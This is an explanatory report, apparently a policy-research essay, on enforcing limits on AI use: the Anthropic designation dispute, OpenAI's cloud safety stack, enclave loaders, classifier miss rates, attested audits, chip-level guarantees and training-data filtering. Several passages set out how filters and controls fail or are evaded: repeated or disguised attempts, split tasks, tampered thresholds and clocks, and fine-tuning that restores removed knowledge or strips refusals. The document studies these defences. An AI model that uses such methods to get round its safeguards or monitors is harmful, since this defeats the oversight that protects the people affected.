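On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March the Department designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes.

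The courts have disagreed about this. In August, the California court struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. They accepted the Department's fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The court therefore gave considerable weight to the model's trained behaviour,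 the one thing Anthropic still determined after delivery.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that no company can commit itself to safeguards if the Department can punish any safeguard it dislikes (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

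The designation stands for now. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk and that the Department didn't use Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which would be much broader than the two limits in the court record. By May, the Department had agreed to use models and services from eight other technology companies, including xAI and Google, on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

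### How OpenAI tries to keep control

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. The contract lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes", according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), but OpenAI says it has three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a social credit system.

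OpenAI's stated plan for enforcing these red lines doesn't involve sealed weights. OpenAI provides the model only through the cloud, where it runs what it calls a safety stack. The stack includes classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as acceptable and suspicious, and OpenAI can update them while the Department uses the model. OpenAI won't install the model on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as those on drones. Some of its engineers and safety researchers have security clearances and work alongside the government. OpenAI can end the contract if the Department breaks it.

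In the formula's terms, OpenAI still controls P after launch and presumably has software that examines x. The laboratory in the running example has neither advantage once its enclave is running on the company's premises. OpenAI makes a similar comparison, saying that other laboratories have relied mainly on usage policies in national security work.

OpenAI's published contract excerpt is weaker than the company's red line on weapons. It forbids the system to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change wouldn't loosen the limits. But the excerpt specifies a dated version of only one of them, the Department's directive on autonomous weapons.

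OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on an edge device. This is plausible for a drone that loses its connection, but a weapon with a working data link could take instructions from a model in the cloud. OpenAI's classifiers may be able to detect that the model has ranked a list of targets, but they can't detect whether an officer checks the list before someone acts on it. Anyone else who monitors a model's answers has the same difficulty.

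Within days, on 2 March, OpenAI announced an addition to the agreement that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. Intelligence agencies within the Department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service. OpenAI restated the three red lines in July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

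### Who is responsible for what on the company's premises?

OpenAI's approach requires OpenAI to run the service, so it wouldn't work for a customer that insists on keeping everything in its own building. NVIDIA's design is for such customers, and it includes a table of what each party controls and what it must not have access to. The last column below applies the table to the running example.

| Party | Controls | Must not have | Running example |
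|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, contents of the enclave image, key-release policy | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs | Laboratory |
| Enterprise data owner | Approved users, data handling, retention, acceptance of business risk | Unencrypted weights, model keys | Company |
| Platform operator | Machines, firmware updates, network, monitoring | Unencrypted weights, model keys, decrypted memory | Company |
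| Application developer | Application logic, prompt handling, authorisation | Unencrypted weights, model keys | Company or its contractor |
| Confidential computing software provider | Attestation and measurement tools | Model keys, unless it runs the key service | Outside vendor |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, rules for checking evidence | Administration of the machines, by default | Laboratory |
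| End user | Prompts and files | Model internals, administrative control | Company's staff |

The company and its staff can fill four of the seven roles. Nobody outside the company has the job of checking what it uses the model for. The entries closest to such a check are the approved users and the acceptance of business risk, and the company controls both. The application developer decides how to authorise requests, but under the company's policy.

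The table also lists the operational logs as something the laboratory must not have, presumably because they could reveal the company's business, but signs of misuse would appear in those logs. NVIDIA's design doesn't prevent the application from recording prompts, so the company may well have a complete record. The laboratory can see it only if the contract gives it that right and the company complies.

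The laboratory's remaining way to restrict what the deployer asks is through the enclave image. In the confidential virtual machine version of NVIDIA's design, the laboratory controls the contents of the image, and in the Kubernetes version it controls the serving code. The deployer can't alter either without failing attestation, so any rule the laboratory writes there will apply to every prompt that reaches the model.

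## Can rules on use be enforced by software inside the enclave?

The laboratory can write its rules into P and have the key service release the data key only to that version of P. The rules come entirely from the laboratory's software. The hardware only stops the company from removing them, and it would protect a loader with no rules just as well.

### What the loader would do

Suppose the laboratory wants to keep the insurer from using the model for cyberattacks or weapons research. Its loader could handle each prompt as follows:

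1. Check that the company's licence has not expired.
2. Check that the company has not used up its allowance of prompts.
3. Run a filter on the prompt, then run the model and filter the answer as it appears.
4. Write an entry in a log and send out the answer.

The filter that enforces these rules is usually a classifier, often a smaller language model. Attestation proves that the approved filter is in the program, and an audit of the code can show that every prompt must pass through it. Together they establish that this filter ran on every request, but not that it classified any of them correctly.

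Even the first part fails if the measurement leaves something out. A classifier gives each text a score and blocks it above a threshold. If the loader reads the threshold from a settings file that the company supplies, the company can set it so high that nothing is blocked, and the measurement will still match. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes such gaps as perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail, and notes that the security firm Trail of Bits stressed them in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service. The measurement, or a check that the measured program makes, has to cover the settings, the filter's own weights and the commands that start the program.

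If the counter for a rate limit exists only in the enclave's memory, a restart sets it back to zero, and each additional enclave has its own counter. The laboratory can avoid this by issuing each enclave a licence for, say, 50,000 prompts and binding it to the enclave's temporary key. A restart erases that key, so the company has to ask for a new licence. Attestation shows that an enclave counts its own prompts, but the laboratory needs its record of key releases to know how many enclaves there are.

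P can log the time, length and filter score of each request. If every entry includes a hash of the previous one, the company can't delete an entry from the middle without breaking the chain. It can still delete the latest entries or refuse to hand over the log, because it owns the disks. The laboratory could renew the licence only if it receives a complete log. Attestation then proves that P wrote the entries, but the log can't show what the company did with the answers.

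An expiry date requires a clock, but a virtual machine normally gets the time from its host, so an administrator could set the clock back by a year. P therefore needs a recent time signed by someone outside the company, or a licence that expires after a set number of tokens. P must also stop the model when the licence ends, because the weights are already in memory and P no longer needs the data key.

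None of this binds a company that can forge an attestation, because it can run the weights in its own program.

### How accurate are the filters?

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), refused an extra 0.38% of conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that adds much less compute.

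The new system has two stages. The first is a probe, a very small classifier that reads numbers the model already computes internally while writing an answer, so it adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a language model, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. It needs 3.5% of the computing power of the previous generation of filters. If that generation needed about as much computing power as the original system, the new one adds less than 1% to the computing power needed to run the model.

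To test the filters, the company paid people to attack them with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it got more than five answers with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The attackers found one high-risk attack in about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours. No attack worked on all eight questions.

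In tests of an older system, 695,000 attempts had produced 13 high-risk attacks. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four, so finding only one is encouraging but could partly be luck. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that experts outside the paid programme used automated tools and considerable effort to break an intermediate version on all the questions.

Google DeepMind's results for cyberattacks look worse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared probes with ordinary language models instructed to spot harmful prompts. The table shows two of each. "Hidden in a story" means another model rewrote the attack as part of a narrative.

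| Classifier | Misses, plain attacks | Misses, attacks over several turns | Misses, hidden in a story | False alarms, harmless security questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 20.9% | 33.9% | 6.7% |
| Probe the researchers selected | 8.6% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| Probe found by automated search | 9.7% | 32.1% | 27.6% | 5.4% |

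False alarms on short everyday prompts were much rarer, between 0.1% and 0.7%. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was used on only about 8% of prompts, gave a lower overall error than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

The two companies' figures aren't comparable. Google counts single prompts that get past a filter on the input alone, while Anthropic filters the answers too and counts methods that work on most of a set of questions. Cyberattacks are also particularly hard to filter, because a request to attack a system closely resembles a request to defend it. Kramár and colleagues suspect that some errors come from wrongly labelled test prompts, but they still say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

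Both companies tested their filters on models they run themselves, but the same software should work in an enclave. A probe is well suited to this because the activations it reads are already in the enclave. A second-stage filter with 8 billion parameters would need another 16 GB of memory. That fits in the 43 GB that the laboratory's model leaves free on a B200, but it would leave less space for prompts.

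### A hundred attempts at 99%

If a filter blocks 99% of harmful attempts, the company can keep trying until one gets through. If each attempt is independent, the chance that the filter blocks all of the first 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one gets through. That chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt and reaches 95% at the 299th. With the 8.6% miss rate in the table, it reaches 59% after ten attempts.

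Real attempts aren't independent. Sending the same prompt a hundred times may produce a hundred identical refusals, but an attacker who learns from each refusal and rewords the prompt may succeed sooner than the formula predicts. One success may also be of little use if the project needs twenty good answers.

Disguising a question also often makes the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such disguises on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly when asked plainly, 32% with one disguise, and 49% with the other.

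Still, the number of attempts matters a great deal on the company's own premises. At two answers per second, a script could make 198,000 attempts in about 28 hours. It might well find nothing in that time, since Anthropic's testers were people who thought about each attack, but it could run for months. A limit of 1,000 prompts a day would stretch the same number of attempts to more than six months, but it would also make the model useless to an insurer with 10,000 letters a day.

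A better limit might count only blocked prompts. If P locks after ten of them, an attacker facing the 99% filter has just under a 10% chance of getting a prompt through before the lock. But at Anthropic's rate of one refusal in 2,000, an honest insurer that sends 10,000 prompts a day would have five blocked each day and be locked out after two days. The laboratory could raise the limit to a few hundred a month, but that would restore most of the attacker's chance of success.

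### Why updates and bans are harder on a disconnected site

An online service can supplement its real-time filter with other safeguards, including some that work after the fact. One of Anthropic's risk reports lists offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty (payments to people who report weaknesses) alongside real-time classifiers. If staff discover a new jailbreak, they can search past traffic for it, close the accounts that used it and retrain the filter.

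The filter can also be changed quickly when it is too strict. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model, Opus 5. Over the next several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. This cut the diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, and customers didn't have to install anything.

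On the company's premises, a new filter requires a new loader. The laboratory has to build the loader, let the company check it, add its new measurement to the key service's policy and wait for the company to restart the enclave. A fallback like Anthropic's would also require a second model inside the enclave. The laboratory may not learn about the jailbreak, because it sees no traffic.

Bans work poorly too. An online service can close one employee's account and leave the others open, but the laboratory has a single customer with one licence, so a ban over one person's conduct cuts off every claims handler. P could keep separate accounts for the staff, but the company decides who gets a login.

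The laboratory can't rely on sending a stop signal either, because the machine's owner controls which messages reach it and can block the signal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and concludes that the only reliable remote off-switch is permission that expires unless someone renews it.

With an expiring licence, the company has to accept the new filter or lose the model. The site doesn't need a permanent connection, since an employee could carry the enclave's request out on a storage device and bring the signed licence back in. If licences last three months, a jailbreak found on the second day works for nearly the whole period, but if they last only a day, the insurer's claims department stops whenever the courier is late or the laboratory's server is down.

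Expiry can't take back answers that the company already has, and it gives the laboratory no information about misuse.

### Can someone check the rules without reading the prompts?

The laboratory might learn too little from a log of filter scores and too much from a log of prompts. Gloria Z, who wrote her study during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes verifying how a system handles data instead of looking at the data. Every prompt goes through the filter. If the filter flags one, the conversation goes to a second enclave, where another model decides what to do under published privacy rules. An outside auditor requests attestations from both enclaves and reads their code, but never sees a conversation. Both programs could send out totals, for example that P blocked 40 of last month's 300,000 prompts as possible cyberattacks.

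Gloria Z suggests that auditors could use the same method to check that a government isn't using AI for surveillance. Someone would still have to define surveillance precisely enough for a filter to detect it.

Monitoring on behalf of a regulator is still a proposal, but the technology it would build on is already in use. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and a smaller company, Tinfoil, run private AI services in confidential virtual machines. *OpenPcc* describes a working open-source system on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. The system adds less than 10% to the time the GPU takes to process a request, on top of the confidential hardware's own overhead. However, it is designed to protect the user's privacy rather than to enforce rules on use, and it explicitly leaves jailbreaks out of scope.

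The main gap is that an attestation covers only one virtual machine, so the host can start a second one with no monitor in it. This isn't a serious problem for the laboratory's model, because the second machine won't receive the key, but it is for anyone who wants to know everything a data centre does. Gloria Z estimates that a centre with 10,000 GPUs could hide 1% of its capacity and, in about 100 days, complete a training run at the strict limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. She sees no settled design for closing this gap.

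### Attested safety tests

An enclave can also prove that a model has taken a test. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues address a situation in which the developer won't show its weights and the auditor won't show its questions, since a developer who knew them could train the model to pass. The test works as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor each verify an enclave. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test.
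2. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score. The statement goes into a public log.
3. When a user later sends a prompt, another enclave checks that it has loaded the same model. It returns the answer with a signed statement that links the prompt, the answer, the model and the score.

The system runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use ordinary processors. The evaluation used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The compressed model scored 51.4% on general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU.

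The enclave generated 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 on the GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU matches the ordinary processor, while the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but they haven't built one.

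The laboratory could use such a statement to show the insurer or a regulator that the sealed model is the one that passed the safety test. But the test covers only a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, and the company can send any prompt it likes. A good score suggests that dangerous answers are less likely, but it doesn't rule them out.

### Rules in the chip itself

So far, the rule has been part of a program that the model owner chose. Petrie and colleagues want AI chips to be able to enforce rules whichever program they run. They call this idea flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). The British research agency ARIA commissioned their study.

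Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second, smaller processor that monitors all data going in and out. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and might disable the chip permanently. The second processor could block a model from running without specified safeguards, or stop the weights from being sent to a chip without the same protection. It could also require a valid licence for large training runs. Chips would stop working unless they were updated regularly, perhaps every three months.

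The case would address the physical attacks that current enclaves don't withstand. Nobody could buy such a chip when the proposal appeared. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls FlexHEGs "conceptual" and recommends working on simpler licensing mechanisms in the meantime. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers less ambitious routes, including new firmware for existing chips and a modified network card that would act as the second processor.

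| Method | Stage | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on prompts and answers | In use in online services | Live traffic and large attack tests |
| Open confidential serving | Working prototype | Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on an H100 |
| Attested safety tests | Working prototype | Compressed Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors |
| Monitoring for regulators without reading prompts | Design | Similar private AI services are in use |
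| FlexHEG | Concept | Design studies |

### What a rule can't see

A single request often doesn't show the user's purpose. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for weaknesses in a computer system, which looks the same whether the user means to repair or exploit them. Anthropic has a similar problem in biology, because scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

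The laboratory can partly avoid the question by blocking a whole subject for customers who don't need it. An insurer has little reason to ask about growing viruses, so its loader can refuse nearly all of virology, while a vetted research institute gets a more permissive loader. Anthropic already offers verified life scientists looser biology safeguards in its online service. The key service could enforce the same distinction by releasing each customer's key only to that customer's loader. This works well for dangerous subjects far from the customer's business, but it can't stop an insurer from using the model to find excuses to reject claims, because the insurer needs the model to read claims.

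Splitting a task can also defeat a filter. In one attack on Anthropic's older system, testers scattered the pieces of a question through a computer program and told the model to reassemble them. The newer filters check the answer together with the prompt, which reduced the rate of high-risk attacks by about half, but they still cover only one conversation at a time. P could compare sessions over several weeks, but it would have to store the insurer's prompts, and the company could still send half of the task to another model.

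Chip-level rules have the same weakness on a larger scale. Petrie and colleagues describe a large system built from several smaller models, each within the limits. A chip running one of these models can't detect that the model is part of a larger system. They suggest requiring a verified connection to a human user, so that one model's output can't pass as a person's question. They also suggest supplementing the chip-level rules with inspections and reports from whistleblowers.

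Whoever writes the rules gains power over everyone who uses the chips or the model. For FlexHEG, Petrie and colleagues propose that several major states approve each rule, or that chips only verify claims and never block anything. They also propose permanently guaranteeing some harmless uses, though a mistake in that guarantee would be hard to correct.

Expiring licences also give the laboratory more power over the deployer, which could otherwise keep relying on the loader it had inspected. The laboratory can demand a stricter filter at every renewal, and the insurer must accept it or stop using the model. An army that rejects any supplier's veto over its operations would be unlikely to sign such a contract.

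## Can a dangerous capability be kept out of a model during training?

A filter in the loader can miss a harmful prompt, and a thief who decrypts the weights can run them without the loader. Both problems matter less if the weights never contained the dangerous knowledge. In the formula P(w, x), the deployer chooses x and a thief can replace P, but the answer still depends on w. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, gives the example of a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb. Such a model is unlikely to help a bomb-maker even if it never refuses a request.

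If the laboratory leaves virology out of the training data for the insurer's model, the insurer, its administrators and anyone who steals the weights all get a model with limited knowledge of virology, whatever hardware they use. But the laboratory has to decide this before training, and a deployer who can add knowledge afterwards can weaken the limit.

### How do researchers show that a capability is missing?

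Most studies use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The questions cover knowledge that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. One question is which viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells) work in both dividing and non-dividing cells. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores 25% on average.

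The raw score can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. In *Deep Ignorance*, the paper behind EleutherAI's post, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, while their unfiltered model scored only slightly above 50%. They therefore made two stricter versions of the test. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and hides the options, so the model has to rate each possible answer separately.

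A low score can be just as misleading, because the model may be refusing to answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, scored zero on a test of written answers about biological threats. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained it to stop refusing and gave it further biology training. Its score then rose above that of human experts, which suggests that the original weights already held all or nearly all of the knowledge it needed.

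Even an accurate score on such questions is weak evidence of how well a model would do real tasks. The same retrained model still did far worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. WMDP also doesn't test whether a model can interpret a photograph of a failed experiment or use software tools.

A more demanding test is to train the model on the missing material and measure how quickly it catches up with an unfiltered model. If a few steps of training are enough, the knowledge was probably only suppressed. However, a better attack than the one the researchers tried might succeed sooner.

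### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep a subject out of a model is to remove it from the text used in pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter for knowledge related to biological weapons. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted subject and lists their key terms.
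2. A simple program searches every training document for these terms. It keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which is about 92% of the total.
3. A small classifier reads each remaining document and estimates how likely it is to contain the unwanted knowledge.
4. The program removes documents that score above a chosen threshold.

The whole filtering process used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, because the classifier ran on only a small share of the text. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the term search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage of training.

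Much of the removed text was harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter found 98% of the target documents, but that these made up only 44% of what it flagged. A laboratory can lose fewer harmless documents by raising the filter's threshold, but then more dangerous ones get through.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The models trained on filtered data scored about as well as guessing on the version of WMDP with hidden options. They scored lower than the model trained on unfiltered data on the ordinary multiple-choice version, but kept some knowledge or some ability to guess the answers. The researchers saw no loss of skill in unrelated subjects.

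The filtered models also withstood much more retraining than models whose makers had tried to suppress the knowledge afterwards. The researchers report that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back at all, though it quickly undid one of the suppression methods.

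### How much does it cost to put the knowledge back?

Fine-tuning for ten thousand steps is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand.

They think data is the harder part. Creating the WMDP questions and associated documents cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to collect than a harmless stand-in. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how good the material has to be.

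Maiwald and colleagues studied a case where data is easy to get. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, much as a language model fills in missing words, and left all viral proteins out of the training data. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins and about as well on others. Further training on the omitted sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, but it would have to be enormously higher to deter a company.

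As long as the loader only runs the model, the enclave blocks this kind of retraining, just as it blocks retraining that removes refusals. If the insurer extracts the weights or the loader allows fine-tuning, the laboratory has to rely on suitable training data being hard to find.

### Why do other filtering experiments look less successful?

Anthropic's experiment from the same month had a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. They kept the number of training documents equal so that the filtered model wouldn't do worse because it had less training data. The filter covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

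Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because it counts only accuracy above the 25% expected by chance, which fell from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. Tests of general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant drop. The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge, so the experiment is better evidence of whether filtering damages other skills than of whether it can make a capable model safe.

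The experiment also shows how hard it is to choose a filter. Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier, from a list of suspicious names to a large language model with written instructions. The large model was the best at sorting test documents, but it was too expensive to run on all the training data. When the researchers used it to recheck text that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without filtering. They suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real web pages. A laboratory may discover such a mistake only after paying for a full training run.

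OpenAI's results for gpt-oss seem even worse for filtering. OpenAI removed hazardous biology from the training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several other biology sources. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not halved the biology data, and found no sign that gpt-oss was worse at biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case where filtering was ineffective. But the comparison mainly tests the effect of the halving, and a model trained on half of a large collection of biology text can still learn most of what the full collection covers.

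Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents may work better. An article about vaccination might contain three sentences of virology and forty about the economics of public health, and a document filter has to keep or remove all of it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) replaced only the unwanted tokens with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict them. They tested this by removing medical content, because models of the size they could train are too weak to show dangerous capabilities.

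The largest filtered model had 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model could predict medical text equally well with only about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, it needed about 1/30. The filtered model scored close to chance on questions from two medical exams, slightly worse than usual in biology, and normally in other subjects. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, which is encouraging because deployed models are far larger than any in these experiments.

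Filtering training data seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. Researchers who removed rude and otherwise harmful text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, while a model can pick up a tendency to be rude or compliant almost anywhere. If this is right, a laboratory could use filtering to supply an insurer with a model that is ignorant of virology, but filtering could not remove the model's ability to invent reasons to reject claims.

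Outsiders can't easily tell how much developers filter their training data. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies could certainly filter their data, but are "incredibly secretive" about what it contains. According to EleutherAI, developers that mention filtering don't say how much data they removed or what difference it made. The insurer would therefore have to rely on the laboratory's word, or on test results such as a WMDP score.

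### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

If a data filter misses a dangerous document, the model learns from it as it would from any other. Gradient routing is meant to limit the damage from such mistakes. The model can train on the dangerous text, but most of what it learns from it goes into a small group of weights, which the lab deletes after training.

In normal training, the model makes a prediction, and the computer calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. Any example can change any weight, so knowledge of virology is spread across the whole model. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on the example.

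The method comes from *Gradient Routing* (2024), by Cloud and colleagues. In their largest test, they trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters so that what it learned from 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", was directed to a small part of its first eight layers, and then deleted that part. Even after some retraining on virology, the model's loss (its error in predicting text) was 0.182 higher on texts related to biological weapons and 0.032 higher on ordinary educational web pages.

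Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called selective gradient masking. A toy network with two weights, r for general knowledge and f for dangerous knowledge, illustrates how it works. The network multiplies its input by each weight and adds the results, so it predicts r + f when the input is 1. Both weights start at 1, the correct answer is 3, and each training step changes a weight by a tenth of the error.

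| Label of the example | Weights used | Prediction | Error | r after the step | f after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | r and f | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Harmless | r only | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| None | r and f | 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

On a dangerous example, the network uses both weights, f and r, for its prediction, but training changes only f. On a harmless example, the network predicts with f switched off, so training adjusts r to work without it. An example without a label changes both. After training, the laboratory sets f to zero, which removes what the network stored there and does little damage to what it stored elsewhere. A real model has many weights like f in every layer. In one experiment, they made up one of 32 attention heads (the units that relate the tokens of a text to each other) and 64 of 4,096 other units.

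The toy network is too simple to show the method's main advantage. In a real network, the weights set aside for virology soon become the ones that respond most strongly to it. When the model later trains on an unlabelled virology text, most of the change is to those weights. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how strongly unlabelled examples changed each group of weights.

### Does it work better than filtering when labels are wrong?

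To test this, they trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of a model trained normally on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. With perfect labels, filtering was at least as good, so the method is useful mainly when labels contain mistakes, as real ones do.

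In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues tried to keep biology out of a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They compared selective masking with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then measured how much biology text each model needed to catch up with a model trained on everything. The last row shows a common unlearning method, which is applied after training.

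| Method | Fine-tuning steps to catch up | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Selective masking | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Unlearning | 50 | 13 million |

Selective masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter, and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. But it was no harder to reverse than the strict filter, and it made training on general knowledge less efficient by about 5–6%, which would be expensive for a frontier model.

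The largest follow-up so far reaches 5 billion parameters, about 20 times the size of the Wikipedia model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model a separate group of extra neurons, or module, for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of code. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on that subject. When the researchers removed the labels from half of the data, their method removed more of the model's knowledge of these subjects than filtering did. They don't yet know what happens when labelling mistakes follow a pattern, such as when a classifier regularly misses texts in one language.

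A single training run with four modules can produce 16 versions of a model. A laboratory could therefore give its customers different weights as well as different filters. It could presumably encrypt each module with its own key and use the key service to control which customers' enclaves receive each key.

No developer appears to use this method in a product yet. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that none of the company's production models use it and that the company isn't sure they ever will. Later in July 2026, in a statement on models that anyone can download, Anthropic mentioned the research as a possible way to make such models safer.

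### What if the deployer supplies the missing text?

A model whose training data was filtered to remove a subject can still use information about that subject supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. A method that alters the model after training prevented this, but it also failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summaries.

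On its own premises, the company can paste any text into the prompt or connect the model to a search engine. The laboratory can't use a better training filter to keep the model from using that information, because a model that couldn't use new information in a prompt would be useless for reading claims letters.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is convincing when the document contains the answer, as it did in their test, but less so when a beginner has to combine twenty papers, understand the jargon and work out why an experiment failed. A model might be most useful for that kind of work. But the user has to know which twenty papers to look for, and a model without the background knowledge can't identify them. Filtering probably still makes things harder for a beginner, but much less so for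 an expert with good access to the literature.

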